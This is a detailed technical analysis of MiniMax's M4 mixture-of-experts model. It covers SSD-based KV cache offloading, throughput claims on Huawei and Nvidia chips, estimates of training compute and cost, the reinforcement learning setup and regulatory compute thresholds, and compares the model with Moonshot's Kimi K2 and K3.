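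Other developers have made their caches even smaller than M4's. An older standard design, with eight key-value heads of 128 numbers each at 16 bits, needs 4,096 bytes per token and layer. M4 needs 256 bytes, about 6 percent as much. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* puts the cache of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another large Chinese model, at roughly 2 percent of such a design. Xiaomi uses sliding windows instead. According to its *Full-Pipeline Inference Optimization for MiMo-V2.5 Series*, 60 of the 70 layers in MiMo-V2.5-Pro read only the latest 128 tokens, so only the other ten have caches that keep growing with the text. MiniMax had already rejected sliding windows for M2. M4 keeps the full vector for every token and stores most of these vectors in cheaper memory.

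### How MFlashKV moves the cache to SSDs

M4 cannot discard the blocks it doesn't select, because it may select them for a later token. MiniMax's MFlashKV system keeps the full cache on solid-state drives (SSDs), which are slower and much cheaper than HBM. HBM holds only the index, the first and most recent blocks of each active conversation, and older blocks that the model reads often.

Once the index branch has selected the blocks for a layer, MFlashKV finds which ones are missing from HBM. The AI chip requests these directly from the SSDs while it continues with the preceding layers. Attention starts only when all the blocks have arrived, so a late block delays the token. At 8 bits, a block of 16 tokens takes up 16 × 256 = 4,096 bytes, which is exactly one SSD page, so the system doesn't waste bandwidth reading data it won't use.

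Keeping the frequently used blocks in HBM is essential. If M4 had to fetch every selected block from the SSDs, it would read 128 × 4,096 bytes in each of 68 layers, or about 36 megabytes per token. Generating 100 tokens per second for one user would require 3.6 GB per second, and doing so for 16 users would require 57 GB per second, more than several fast drives can supply.

Earlier systems also moved KV caches out of HBM. *PolarKV* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) mentions several that use ordinary server memory, remote memory or distributed storage. The paper's own system, which runs on Alibaba's cloud, cut the wait for the first token of an answer by up to 80 percent. MFlashKV's task is harder because it fetches data from SSDs the whole time the model is generating an answer.

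In MiniMax's tests it did so with almost no loss of speed. 快科技's *仅0.6%成本绕过HBM卡脖子 国产大模型MiniMax开源MFlashKV优化技术* (2026) reports 99.3 percent of the throughput of a system that keeps the whole cache in HBM, and a median of 14.2 milliseconds per token. It also reports 39 percent more output, thanks to the SSDs' larger capacity. The two throughput figures are compatible if the first was measured with the same number of conversations on both systems and the second with as many as the SSD system could hold.

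MiniMax also claims a cost reduction of about 99.4 percent, according to ITBear科技资讯's *MiniMax开源MFlashKV 大模型KV缓存降本新路径* (2026). This appears to be the price difference between SSDs and HBM. 快科技 gives $1.25 per gigabyte for SSDs and $220 for HBM, which makes SSDs 99.4 percent cheaper. At those prices, storage for a million-token cache costs about $22 on SSDs and $3,800 in HBM. The cost of running M4 falls by much less, because the weights, the index and the frequently used blocks stay in HBM and the chips cost the same.

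### Faster attention is not an equally faster model

MiniMax's launch post credits MSA2 with increasing "prefilling and decoding throughput" by factors of 4.48 and 8. Park's summary of the technical report shows that these figures come from a narrower test. MiniMax measured how many operations per second the attention kernel performed, a kernel being a program that carries out one step of the model's computation on a chip. With M3's MSA set to 1, the results were:

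| Stage | MSA2 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro's attention |
|---|---|---|
| Training, forward pass | 3.98 | 3.57 |
| Training, backward pass | 1.54 | 0.96 |
| Prefill | 4.48 | 3.26 |
| Decoding | 8.00 | 6.30 |

MSA2 performs about 450 operations for every byte of cache it reads, because 128 heads use the same vector. The chip therefore spends less time waiting for memory and completes more operations per second. Some of those operations are the additional arithmetic that so many heads require, so tokens per second do not rise in proportion.

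The test also left out the index branch. At a million tokens, this branch compares 16 query heads with 250,000 compressed keys. That takes about 1 billion operations per layer for each new token, more than four times the number needed for the attention that MiniMax measured.

Attention is only part of decoding time, which also includes the experts, communication and other work. If attention took up a hypothetical 40 percent of that time, making it eight times as fast would make the whole model only about 1.5 times as fast.

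### M4 on Huawei's chip and its rivals on Nvidia's

MiniMax's main evidence for the whole model's speed is a test on the 950DT, in which M4 generated 1,589 tokens per second per chip while each user received 100 tokens per second. 中国宁波网's *全新模型发布 国产大模型迎来新突破* (2026), a reprint of a Xinhua article, specifies that this is decoding throughput, so the per-chip figure may not count the chips that read the prompts. MiniMax says the result is three times that of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 on the GB300, which implies about 530 tokens per second per chip for Kimi. MiniMax took the Kimi figure from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

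The comparison changes both the model and the chip, so it can't support 快科技's conclusion that M4's optimizations let the 950DT rival the GB300. 自由時報's *中國MiniMax推出2.74兆參數M4模型可降低對高頻寬記憶體依賴* (2026) makes the same objection and notes that MiniMax did not compare M4 on the two chips. Downing's *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals* (2026) and MiniMax both describe the result as M4 on Huawei's chip against other models on Nvidia's.

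The test makes it plausible that the 950DT's low arithmetic speed matters little for decoding. At two operations per active parameter, generating 1,589 tokens per second takes about 0.21 quadrillion operations per second, roughly 11 percent of what the chip can do at 4 bits. Memory is more likely to be the limit, and the 950DT has half the GB300's memory capacity and bandwidth, compared with 13 percent of its arithmetic speed. If memory is the limit, M4 would probably run considerably faster on a GB300.

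Practical batches are also far smaller than the ideal. A chip producing 1,589 tokens per second can serve about 16 users at 100 tokens per second each. Without speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes several tokens for the large one to check at once, a batch of 12,288 tokens would then need about 770 chips. With 64 chips, each expert would receive only about 11 tokens per pass.

According to Park, M4 loses its advantage on the GB300 above about 130 tokens per second per user, where its throughput falls below that of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, another Chinese open-weight model. Faster answers require shorter passes and usually smaller batches, so fewer tokens use each expert every time it is read from memory. This would hurt a very sparse model on a chip with lower bandwidth. M4's service runs fairly close to that speed. In *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？*, Mo (2026) measured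 an average of about 120 tokens per second in MiniMax Code, the company's coding tool, though the measurement doesn't show which chips ran the model or how many users shared them.

Throughput must also fall in very long conversations, and is unlikely to reach 1,589 tokens per second at M4's maximum text length. At a million tokens, a chip would have to read the 2.2 GB index for each new token, which takes a 950DT about half a millisecond. Doing this for 16 users would take almost 9 of the 10 milliseconds available per pass.

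Outsiders can measure the quality and speed of M4's answers through its API, the interface that lets customers' programs use the model. The API doesn't let them measure throughput per chip, how much HBM each conversation uses, or how evenly the routers spread tokens among the experts. MiniMax has released MFlashKV's code, including support for the 950DT, so others can test how fast it reads from SSDs. But they need M4's weights to check how often the blocks M4 needs are already in HBM, and whether the SSDs really cause no delay.

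Publishing the weights would also allow the missing comparison of M4 on both chips. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3.1 Flash Inference Benchmarks* reports public, reproducible test runs of an earlier MiniMax model. vLLM (2026) also tested that model on the GB300 when adding support for it in October.

### What the API price indicates

Outside China, MiniMax's price for a million tokens is $0.80 if they are new input, $0.05 if they are input already stored in a cache, and $3.10 if they are output. In China the prices are 5, 0.3 and 20 yuan, according to Yicai's *MiniMax发布旗舰模型M4* (2026). The large discount for cached tokens fits a system that keeps caches on cheap SSDs, and it makes M4 attractive for coding agents.

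The prices show how MiniMax wants to compete, but not what M4 costs to run. MiniMax had already cut prices sharply in October to attract cost-conscious customers, according to a headline listed in 财新网's *MiniMax 2.74万亿大参数模型终发布 股价一度大涨48%* (2026). A fully occupied 950DT generating 1,589 tokens per second would bring in about $18 an hour from output tokens at the foreign price. Whether that covers the chip's cost depends on what MiniMax pays for chips and electricity, how many more chips it needs to process prompts, and how much of the day all the chips are busy.

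## What M4 cost to train

News coverage of M4's launch does not report how many tokens MiniMax trained the model on, how many chip-hours training took or how much it cost. MiniMax's launch post gives the size of the reinforcement learning (RL) stage relative to pretraining. *Forge V2.0* (2026), MiniMax's post about its RL software, describes work at the scale of a cluster of 10,000 AI chips. M4's active parameter count and data from earlier MiniMax models narrow the estimate of its pretraining compute to a range whose top is about three times its bottom, but the cost in money is less certain.

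### Pretraining compute

At six FLOPs per active parameter, each pretraining token costs M4

6 × 66 billion = 396 billion FLOPs

MiniMax trained M2 on 29.2 trillion tokens. For M3, Nvidia gives about 100 trillion, a mixture of text, images and video. M4's number probably lies somewhere in that range:

| Pretraining tokens | M4 | Dense model of 2.74 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 30 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs | 4.9 × 10²⁶ FLOPs |
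| 50 trillion | 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOPs | 8.2 × 10²⁶ FLOPs |
| 100 trillion | 4.0 × 10²⁵ FLOPs | 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOPs |

The dense model needs 41.5 times as much compute in every row, which is M4's parameter ratio.

The bottom of the range looks too low. Nvidia lists M3 with 22 billion active parameters (other sources give 23 billion), so training it on 100 trillion tokens would have taken about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. If M4 had seen only 30 trillion tokens, MiniMax would have used less compute to pretrain it than its much smaller predecessor. The top of the range also looks doubtful, because MiniMax would have needed about three times M3's compute for a model it launched six months later, during what it describes as a persistent shortage.

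The six-FLOP rule leaves out the comparisons between tokens in attention. If MiniMax used MSA2 throughout pretraining, each of the 128 heads compared a token with at most 2,048 others. Over 68 layers, including the backward pass, these comparisons take at most 48 billion FLOPs per token, or 12 percent of the rule's estimate. The index branch adds little unless the texts are very long.

### Chip-hours and dollars

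The number of chip-hours depends on the speed chips reach in practice, which in MoE training is often far below their peak. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) describes training a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, on racks of 72 linked Nvidia chips. The run reached 21.5 percent of the chips' peak speed. If that peak is 2.5 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second, each chip achieved about 540 trillion.

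Nvidia's engineers did better with DeepSeek-V3 on GB200 chips. Their optimizations raised throughput from 103 trillion to 1,068 trillion FLOPs per second per chip, according to PyTorchKR's summary of their work, *NVIDIA의 Transformer Engine으로 JAX의 Dropless MoE 학습 처리량 약 10배 달성하기* (2026).

The table applies these three speeds to M4, with an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour:

| Speed achieved per chip (FLOPs per second) | 30 trillion tokens | 100 trillion tokens |
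|---|---|---|
| 1,068 trillion | 3.1 million hours, $9 million | 10.3 million hours, $31 million |
| 540 trillion | 6.1 million hours, $18 million | 20.4 million hours, $61 million |
| 103 trillion | 32 million hours, $96 million | 107 million hours, $320 million |

The last row shows the cost of training with untuned software, which MiniMax is unlikely to have used. The first two rows give a range of $9 million to $61 million. At prices from $2 to $5 per chip-hour, the range widens to between $6 million and $102 million. Training would take 13 to 85 days on ten thousand of these chips.

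These are rental prices for Nvidia chips. MiniMax may have paid more per unit of computation if it used slower chips or had trouble getting chips. The cost also depends on numerical precision, because chips perform 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit. Park reports speeds for MSA2's training in BF16, a 16-bit format, which suggests that MiniMax used 16 bits for at least the attention part of pretraining.

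At the same speeds and price, the dense model would cost between about $380 million and $2.5 billion. The real gap would be smaller, because a dense model doesn't have to send tokens to experts on other chips and usually runs each chip closer to its peak speed. If it reached 40 percent of peak speed, compared with 21.5 percent for M4, it would cost about 22 times as much as M4 instead of 41.5 times.

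### How much went to reinforcement learning

MiniMax says RL used 20 percent as much compute as M4's pretraining. That adds 2.4 × 10²⁴ to 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, bringing the total for both stages to between 1.4 × 10²⁵ and 4.8 × 10²⁵. If RL used chips as efficiently as pretraining, the two stages together would have cost $11 million to $73 million at $3 per chip-hour.

RL probably uses chips less efficiently, because much of the work is generating text. When M4 generates 1,589 tokens per second, it uses only about 11 percent of the 950DT's 4-bit arithmetic speed. So if the 20 percent refers to FLOPs, RL's share of the cost was likely higher. If it refers to chip time, that share was closer to 20 percent and RL used fewer FLOPs.

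Generating a token and learning from it together take roughly 8 × 66 billion = 528 billion FLOPs. At that rate, the RL budget would cover between 4.5 trillion and 15 trillion tokens of M4's own attempts at tasks. The true number depends on how much tool output M4 processed and how many attempts MiniMax discarded.

According to 雷峰网's *中国模型的大规模 RL 终于跑通了*, an account of the technical report, MiniMax started from one fine-tuned model and trained separate specialist models on 28 kinds of task in at least seven fields. Each specialist had its own tasks, software environments and scoring rules, and MiniMax could train them in parallel on different clusters.

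MiniMax then combined the specialists' skills in a single model through distillation, in which one model learns from another. The general model attempted the tasks, and the relevant specialist scored every token of its attempts, so the specialists didn't have to run through each task again. MiniMax first trained on only the opening parts of attempts and lengthened them as training went on. In tests on three benchmarks, this took about 40 percent of the GPU-hours needed to train on full attempts, and the general model matched or slightly beat the specialists.

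MiniMax also trained M4 to finish tasks with less text. Penalizing only reasoning can lead a model to think less at each step but make more tool calls and corrections, so MiniMax penalized both reasoning tokens and the number of turns. In an experiment on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, total output fell by about 20 percent.

According to 虎嗅网's *测了两天，简单来说一说MiniMax M4吧* (2026), a review of the model, the gains from RL had not leveled off and MiniMax plans to raise RL's share to 50 percent. If that share is relative to pretraining compute, RL would get half as much compute as pretraining, 2.5 times the ratio for M4. If it is a share of the two stages' combined compute, RL would get as much as pretraining, five times the ratio for M4.

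MiniMax also says that RL and evaluation take 30 to 40 percent of its research and development compute. This differs from the figure for M4's RL because it includes evaluation and presumably RL experiments that never went into M4, and because it is a share of all research and development compute, not of one pretraining run. If research and development used three times as much compute as M4's pretraining, for example, RL and evaluation would take 0.9 to 1.2 times the pretraining compute, including 0.2 times for M4's own RL.

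### What the estimate leaves out

The estimate of $11 million to $73 million leaves out failed runs, preliminary experiments, data preparation, evaluation and salaries. It also leaves out the ordinary computers MiniMax needed for RL to run the agents' sandboxes, the isolated environments in which M4 writes and tests code. The launch post describes fault tolerance across on the order of a million sandboxes.

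DeepSeek's published cost of about $5.6 million for V3 has the same limits, since it is chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price and excludes earlier research. Such figures are useful for comparing the efficiency of two training runs but are a poor guide to how much money a new company would need to build a similar model.

### Memory and communication during training

Training requires far more memory than serving. For each parameter, a common setup stores a 2-byte weight, a 2-byte gradient (the direction in which to adjust it), a more precise 4-byte copy of the weight and two 4-byte running averages for the optimizer, the program that makes the adjustments. This is the 16 bytes that Wojdyla counts. M4 would need

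16 × 2.74 trillion = 43.8 TB

which fills the HBM of 153 GB300s or 305 Ascend 950DTs before any of them has processed a token. For RL, MiniMax used an optimizer called Muon for the main weight matrices. Muon usually keeps one running average instead of two, which would reduce the total to about 33 TB, or 229 of the Huawei chips. An even split of 10,000 chips among the 28 specialists would give each about 357, not many more than this minimum. MiniMax may therefore have trained the specialists in several rounds or on more than one cluster.

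Spreading the experts over chips, called expert parallelism, solves the memory problem. In Wojdyla's project, it let the team grow the model from 360 billion to 535 billion parameters with the same 23 billion active. But it also makes the chips exchange data in every MoE layer.

The forward pass transfers up to 1.8 million numbers per token in each direction. The backward pass repeats these transfers, bringing the total to as much as 7.3 million numbers per token, or 14.7 megabytes at 16 bits per number. A chip that achieves 1,068 trillion FLOPs per second processes about 2,700 tokens per second, so it would have to send up to roughly 40 GB per second. A 400-gigabit network link carries 50 GB per second at best. Links inside a rack of 72 Nvidia chips are many times faster, so engineers try to keep the exchange between experts within a rack.

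Handling this exchange poorly can waste most of a cluster's capacity. In Nvidia's first attempt with DeepSeek-V3, communication between chips took up 84 percent of the time the chips' programs ran, according to PyTorchKR. Removing that bottleneck was the main reason for the tenfold speedup.

For the same amount of arithmetic, M4 moves less than a third as much data between chips as DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to eight experts in each of 58 layers and has 37 billion active parameters, while M4 sends each token to four experts in each of 64 layers and has 66 billion. Both represent each token as a vector of 7,168 numbers.

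### Uneven load during training

Wojdyla's team capped the number of tokens per expert, as in the Switch Transformer, and dropped 3.4 percent of token-to-expert assignments. A token that loses one expert still goes through its others, but its output differs slightly from what it would have been without the drop.

Nvidia's engineers chose not to drop any tokens. Each expert therefore processes every token it receives, even when the load is uneven, and the software has to handle blocks whose size isn't known in advance. A chip whose expert receives more tokens than average also needs spare memory to hold them.

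Dropping would affect M4 more than a model that routes each token to more experts. When a token in M4 loses one of its four routed experts, it loses a quarter of them, compared with an eighth in M2 or DeepSeek-V3.

### When training and generation choose different experts

During RL, two programs can compute different probabilities for the same token, a problem that pretraining doesn't have. One program, built for speed, generates M4's attempts at tasks. The other recomputes how likely M4 was to write each token so that it can work out how to adjust the parameters. The two programs may round numbers differently or add them in a different order. In a dense model this changes the probabilities slightly, but in an MoE model a tiny difference in the router's scores can replace one expert with another.

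For example, if the fourth- and fifth-highest scores for a token are 0.6121 and 0.6119, an error of 0.0003 can reverse their order. The token then goes through a different network, and the change carries over into every later layer. This can happen in 64 of M4's layers. If the programs chose different networks in 1 percent of those layers, only 53 percent of tokens would go through the same networks in all 64, compared with 94 percent if the rate were 0.1 percent.

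Training then learns from an attempt as though a slightly different model had written it. The usual correction multiplies each token's effect on training by the ratio

r = probability in the training program / probability when M4 wrote the token

If M4 wrote a token with a probability of 0.02 and the training program computes 0.10 for the same token, the ratio r is 5 and the token counts five times as much as normal. A few such tokens can disrupt training. MiniMax's RL algorithm, CISPO, limits the ratio for each token. With a limit of 2, this token would count twice as much as normal. According to 雷峰网, CISPO also divides by the number of usable tokens, which keeps long and short attempts on the same scale.

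The limit reduces the damage from routing mismatch but does not make the routes match. Developers can make them match by recording the experts chosen during generation and reusing them in training. For M4, this would require storing 64 × 4 = 256 expert numbers per token. At two bytes per number, a million-token attempt would need 512 megabytes.

Low precision widens the gap between the two programs. MiniMax used FP4, a 4-bit format, in RL to save memory and computation. A 4-bit number has at most 16 possible values, and RL often changes a parameter by much less than the distance between neighboring values. For example, if two neighboring values are 1.0 and 1.5 and training raises a parameter from 1.0 to 1.01, ordinary rounding returns it to 1.0, so the change never reaches the model that generates text.

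MiniMax addressed this by starting from high-precision weights or by using stochastic rounding when copying weights to FP4. Stochastic rounding would turn 1.01 into 1.5 with a probability of 2 percent and into 1.0 otherwise, for an average of 1.01. Each parameter is still rounded imprecisely, but small changes are preserved on average across billions of parameters. High-precision starting weights probably help because many are already close to the point where they would round to a different value.

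The varying length of agents' tasks causes another mismatch. At 100 tokens per second, an attempt of 500,000 tokens takes 83 minutes even without waiting for tools, while a short one may end within a minute. If training waited for the slowest attempt, many chips would stand idle. MiniMax's *Forge*, on the first version of the RL software, describes asynchronous scheduling, which lets generation and training run without waiting for each other. Some attempts then come from older versions of the model, so r must also correct for this difference.

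MiniMax built that first version for M2.5, which is less than a tenth of M4's size. It was designed to make RL work with agents of any design, including those whose inner workings the training system cannot access. Forge V2.0 extends the system to models of about 3 trillion parameters, texts of a million tokens and 10,000 accelerators. Hardware failures are routine at that scale. If each chip failed once in five years, a cluster of 10,000 would have a failure about every four and a half hours. According to the launch post, a single failure no longer stops training, even when the system combines several kinds of chips.

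### Which chips did the training

MiniMax names two Chinese chip systems in connection with M4, Huawei's Ascend 950DT and the Zhenwu M890 SuperNode from T-Head, Alibaba's chip company. Yicai writes that MiniMax made full use of them to train a model of this size, but 东方财富网's *MiniMax发布3T级开源旗舰M4 已在国产芯片超节点上推理部署* (2026) and 财新网 mention only inference (running a trained model).

The launch post supports the narrower version. It names the two systems in a passage on MSA2 and MFlashKV that is mainly about decoding, and the only results it gives for the 950DT are for decoding. It adds that this decoding speed allows large-scale RL at low cost. The Huawei chips may therefore have generated attempts during RL, though the post doesn't say so.

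It names no chip for pretraining, but it says that MiniMax "hit the power wall on multiple chip platforms" across most stages of development, including pretraining. A chip hits its power wall when it draws as much electricity as its limits allow, a sign that it is busy. The sentence suggests that MiniMax pretrained M4 on several kinds of chips, but it could also be true if each stage used a different kind.

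Arithmetic speed alone would not have ruled out the 950DT for training M4. 雷峰网 puts the chip's peak 8-bit speed at about 20 percent of the GB300's. That share of the GB300's speed is about 1 quadrillion operations per second. MiniMax's figure of 13 percent probably refers to 4-bit arithmetic, in which the GB300 has a larger lead. Running at 30 percent of their peak 8-bit speed, 10,000 950DTs could pretrain M4 on 30 trillion tokens in 46 days, or on 100 trillion in 153 days.

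Timing is a stronger objection. Huawei's September 2025 roadmap scheduled the 950DT for the fourth quarter of 2026, and M4 came out on 3 December. Unless MiniMax got large numbers of the chips early, it must have done most or all of the pretraining on other chips.

### Where M4 falls under legal compute thresholds

Two laws use training compute to determine which models need closer oversight. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. The model's developer must evaluate it, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting RL and other later training.

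If RL used 20 percent as much compute as pretraining, M4 passes the EU threshold at 21 trillion pretraining tokens and the Californian one at 210 trillion. It is almost certainly above the EU threshold, since even M2 was trained on 29 trillion tokens. It is very probably below the Californian one, which would require more than twice as many tokens as M3 used. Many US models may be below that threshold too. 虎嗅网 cites a statement by Anthropic that most of its Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs.

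SB 53 also limits its heaviest duties to developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. According to a headline listed by 财新网, MiniMax's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $117 million, more than in the whole of 2025. Those duties would therefore not have applied to MiniMax in 2026 even if M4 had crossed the compute threshold.

Both thresholds are measured in training operations, which scale with a model's active parameters rather than its total parameters. A dense model of M4's total size would cross 10²⁶ FLOPs after about 6 trillion tokens of pretraining. If greater sparsity makes models more capable for the same compute, the models that fall below a fixed threshold will become more capable as sparsity increases.

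## Moonshot's Kimi models, from K2 to K3.1

Two of Moonshot's models are similar enough to M4 to compare in detail. Kimi K2, from July 2025, has the same number of routed experts per layer as M4, and Kimi K3, from July 2026, has almost the same total size. Moonshot also published an experiment on how the expert ratio affects the compute needed for training.

K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32.6 billion of them per token, according to the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's technical report. One of its 61 layers is dense, and each of the other 60 has one shared expert and 384 routed experts. A token uses eight of the routed experts in each of these layers. K2's expert ratio is therefore 48, and its parameter ratio is about 32. Moonshot took the basic layout from DeepSeek-V3 but increased the number of routed experts from 256 to 384.

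### How Moonshot trained K2

Moonshot pretrained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOPs by the six-FLOP rule. Because good text is scarce, the company tried to get more out of each token, partly by having a language model rewrite texts in different styles. In a test on an early version of K2, training ten times on the original texts gave a score of 23.8 percent on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. Training once on each of ten different rewrites gave 28.9 percent. For K2's actual training data, Moonshot rewrote each large collection at most twice.

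The other method was Muon, the optimizer that MiniMax later used in M4's reinforcement learning. Moonshot had found that models learned more from the same data with Muon than with AdamW, the usual choice. But in a trial model with 53 billion parameters, the attention scores, which measure how well queries match keys, soon rose above 1,000, a level that can make training unstable.

Moonshot's remedy, QK-Clip, checks each attention head's highest score at every training step. If the score exceeds 100, QK-Clip shrinks the weights that produce the head's queries and keys. If a head reached 400, for example, QK-Clip would halve both sets of weights, which cuts the score to 100. K2's highest scores stayed at the limit at first and settled below it after about 30 percent of the training steps. The training loss had no sudden spikes.

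Press reports put the cost of training K2 Thinking, a reasoning version of K2, at $4.6 million. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, said that this "is not an official number" and that the cost is hard to quantify because much of it is research and experiments (Lv, 2025, *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*).

The number is plausible for a single training run. The research group Epoch AI estimates such costs by dividing the run's FLOPs by the speed the chips achieve, then multiplying the resulting chip-hours by a rental price. If we assume that training achieves 25 to 40 percent of a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOPs per second, and that a chip rents for $2 to $3 per hour, K2's pretraining would have cost $4 million to $10 million. Moonshot trained K2.5, which has the same language backbone as K2, on Nvidia's H800 chips, according to Lockwood in *Kimi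 K2.5*.

### The sparsity experiment

Moonshot chose 384 experts after training a series of small models. Each token always used eight routed experts and one shared expert, and the number of active parameters stayed fixed, so every model did the same amount of computation per token. Only the total number of experts changed. Moonshot then compared how much training compute the models needed to reach a validation loss of 1.5, a measure of how poorly they predicted text that they had not trained on:

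| Expert ratio | Routed experts per layer | Compute needed, relative to a ratio of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 64 | 1.69 |
| 16 | 128 | 1.39 |
| 32 | 256 | 1.15 |
| 48 | 384 | 1.00 |
| 64 | 512 | Lower, but no number given |

Doubling the ratio from 8 to 16 saved 18 percent of the compute, and doubling it again to 32 saved 17 percent. Raising it by only half, from 32 to 48, saved another 13 percent, so the benefit of adding experts had not begun to diminish at 48. The loss was lower still at 64.

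Moonshot stopped at a sparsity of 48 because greater sparsity made the infrastructure more complex. At K2's dimensions, the next step, 512 experts per layer, would have added 338 billion parameters, or 338 gigabytes at 8 bits, without increasing the number used per token. An operator would also have needed a batch of 8,192 tokens instead of 6,144 to give each expert 128 tokens.

This experiment tests the expert ratio directly, unlike MiniMax's comparison of expert sizes. Its main weakness is that the models were small, trained with roughly 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOPs, while K2's pretraining took thousands of times as much compute. The experiment also measured prediction loss rather than task performance, and its highest ratio was 64, well below M4's 96.

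Moonshot had a strong reason to look for such savings. Its president, Yutong Zhang, said in early 2026, "We knew we didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute" (Fortune, 2026).

### K2 and M4 have the same number of experts but use them differently

K2 and M4 both have 384 routed experts per MoE layer and a hidden size of 7,168. K2's experts are 2,048 numbers wide, so each has

3 × 7,168 × 2,048 = 44.0 million parameters

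An M4 expert has about 110 million parameters, 2.5 times as many as a K2 expert, according to the reconstruction from MiniMax's headline figures. K2 can be used to test this method because Moonshot published its expert size. Estimating that size from K2's total and active parameters gives 44.7 million, which is 1.4 percent too high. A similar error for M4 would still leave its experts about 2.5 times as large as K2's, but it would make the exact width of 5,120 less certain.

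M4 sends each token to four experts instead of K2's eight, which doubles the expert ratio from 48 to 96. This doesn't reduce the computation, because M4's experts are much larger. A token uses 4 × 110 million = 440 million routed parameters in each MoE layer of M4, compared with 8 × 44 million = 352 million in K2. Over all the MoE layers, the totals are 28 billion for M4 and 21 billion for K2.

M4 uses 33 billion more parameters per token than K2. Only 7 billion of those are in routed experts, and most of the rest are in attention. M4's attention has about 29 billion parameters. K2's has at most 9 billion, because K2 has about 11.5 billion always-active parameters and 2.6 billion of those are in shared experts.

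Moonshot gave K2 64 attention heads, half of DeepSeek-V3's 128, after finding that doubling the heads in small models reduced the loss by only 0.5 to 1.2 percent. With a text of 128,000 tokens, 128 heads would have increased the computation needed to run K2 by 83 percent. M4 has 128 heads but avoids most of that growth because each head attends to only 2,048 selected tokens, however long the text is.

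If K2 used four experts per token, it would have M4's expert ratio and about 22 billion active parameters. Its parameter ratio would be 47, higher than M4's 41.5. Moonshot's experiment doesn't show how well such a model would work, because Moonshot raised the ratio by adding experts and always used eight per token, whereas M4 combines a high ratio with a small number of large experts. K2 has about 11 quadrillion possible combinations of experts per layer, 12 million times as many as M4.

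### Kimi K3 uses more and smaller experts

Moonshot went in the opposite direction with K3. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 896 routed experts per MoE layer, of which a token uses 16, and two shared experts:

| | Kimi K2 | Kimi K3 | MiniMax M4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters (billions) | 1,040 | 2,780 | 2,740 |
| Active parameters (billions) | 32.6 | 104.2 | 66 |
| Parameter ratio | 32 | 27 | 41.5 |
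| MoE layers | 60 | 92 | 64 |
| Routed experts per layer | 384 | 896 | 384 |
| Routed experts used per token | 8 | 16 | 4 |
| Expert ratio | 48 | 56 | 96 |
| Parameters per routed expert (millions) | 44 | 33 | 110 |
| Always-active share of active parameters | 35% | 53% | 57% |

K3 has a higher expert ratio than K2 but a lower parameter ratio, because its always-active parameters grew nearly fivefold. K3 is slightly larger than M4 in total and uses 38 billion (58 percent) more parameters per token. About 20 billion of those are in routed experts, and the rest are in attention, shared experts and other parts that process every token.

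*Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a commentary, says Moonshot made Kimi K3 so large because it believed that developers of open models had concentrated on reinforcement learning and longer reasoning while most of their models stayed near a trillion parameters. Moonshot expected the gap to the best closed models to widen without more investment in pretraining.

K3's routed experts are small because they work on shortened vectors. A matrix reduces each token's vector from 7,168 numbers to 3,584 before the routed experts process it, and a second matrix restores their combined output to full length. The shared experts process the full-length vector. Moonshot calls this design Stable LatentMoE.

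With full-length vectors, each routed expert would have 66 million parameters instead of 33 million, and the routed experts alone would total 5.4 trillion. The two additional matrices add only about 4.7 billion parameters across the model, though every token uses them. The shorter vectors also limit communication between chips. K3 sends up to 16 × 3,584 = 57,344 numbers per token in each MoE layer, the same number as K2 (8 × 7,168). M4 sends half as many because it uses only four experts.

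### Keeping 896 experts busy and stable

*How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, an engineer's account of K3's report and code, describes two problems at this scale. The first was that numbers could grow out of control, because a token now passes through about four matrices in a row on the routed path. Moonshot normalizes the experts' combined output before restoring its length. It also limits the values inside each expert with the function β × tanh(x / β), which leaves small values nearly unchanged and never exceeds β. If β is 25, an input of 2 stays close to 2, and an input of 50 becomes about 24.

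The second was uneven load. With almost a thousand experts, the usual bias adjustment works poorly because a small fixed step corrects the load too slowly and a large one overshoots. Moonshot's Quantile Balancing calculates the size of the correction from the scores in the latest batch.

Suppose an expert should receive two tokens from a small batch. Its scores for three tokens exceed the level needed for selection by 0.30, 0.12 and 0.05, and its scores for the others fall short, so it receives three. Quantile Balancing lowers its bias by 0.05, which leaves only two scores above that level. With a fixed step of 0.001, the same correction would take about 50 batches. In practice, tokens are not distributed perfectly evenly, because all the biases change at once and the new biases apply to a different batch. Moonshot freezes the biases after training.

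Any remaining imbalance could leave chips idle, so Moonshot's MoonEP software reserves space for a small number of redundant experts, which lets it give every chip an equal share of the work. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* notes that Moonshot proved this is possible no matter how uneven the routing is.

### K3's memory needs

K3 needs about as much memory for its weights as M4 would at 4 bits per parameter. Its routed experts use MXFP4, a 4-bit format, while attention and the shared experts use higher precision, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*. If everything outside the routed experts takes 16 bits per parameter, the weights come to about 1.56 terabytes, which fits on six GB300 chips. But Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends 64 or more chips with fast links between them, because expert parallelism works better in large groups.

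K3 handles long texts with a different kind of attention than M4 uses. In 69 of its 93 layers, each head keeps a single matrix of 128 × 128 numbers instead of storing every earlier token. For each new token, the head fades the matrix's old contents, removes what is stored under a similar key and adds the new token's information. Moonshot calls this Kimi Delta Attention. MiniMax's M1 had a similar hybrid design.

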